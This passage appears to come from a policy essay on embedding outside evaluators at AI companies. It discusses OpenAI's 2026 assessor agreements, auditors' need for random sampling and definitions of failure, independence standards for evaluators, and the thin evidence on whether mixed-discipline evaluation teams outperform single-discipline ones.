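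OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026 and presented this as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

Brookings asks how to make the results of such access useful. In the invented case, access alone wouldn't give an auditor the evidence she needs. If the company's staff pick 1,000 conversations for her to read, she can't use them to estimate how often the assistant fails. She could make a rough estimate from a random sample of only 100. She needs access to draw that sample, but she also needs a definition of failure, and the conversations alone won't show her what happened to the parents.

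The auditor's independence matters too. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, says that evaluators should keep editorial control and take no payment that depends on their findings. It also asks companies to embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the Forum's separate independence standard because its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He adds that the standard can't prevent evaluators from softening their findings to be invited back. Including evaluators from several disciplines doesn't solve that problem if they all hope to work for the same company.

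### Do mixed teams produce better evaluations?

There is little direct evidence on whether mixed teams evaluate AI systems better than single-discipline teams, and nobody appears to have published a study that gave both the same system and compared the results. In the ARIA pilot, different methods gave different answers about one application, so an evaluator with only one method may miss something. But the pilot didn't compare teams, and its results can't establish which answer was closer to the truth.

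Singapore's AI Verify Foundation ran a larger practical exercise, reported in *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, in which 16 specialist firms tested AI applications from 17 organisations. The exercise shows that organisations can bring in outside expertise for products already in use, but it had no comparison group either.

The case for mixed teams rests mostly on mistakes that each discipline has caught in the others' work, such as error bars that treated grouped questions as independent, or exam scores that didn't predict how patients would fare. These examples show that the different kinds of expertise are useful, but not that five specialists in one team use them better than one well-read evaluator who asks for advice. A large team also costs more and may take longer to agree.

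A funder could test whether mixed teams predict problems better than single-discipline teams by assigning one of each to each of 20 AI systems, with the same budget. Both teams would predict a system's most serious problems before its release, and independent researchers would later check which ones occurred. Until someone runs this test, a company with a small budget might start with one experienced evaluator and add specialists for the errors that would do the most harm.
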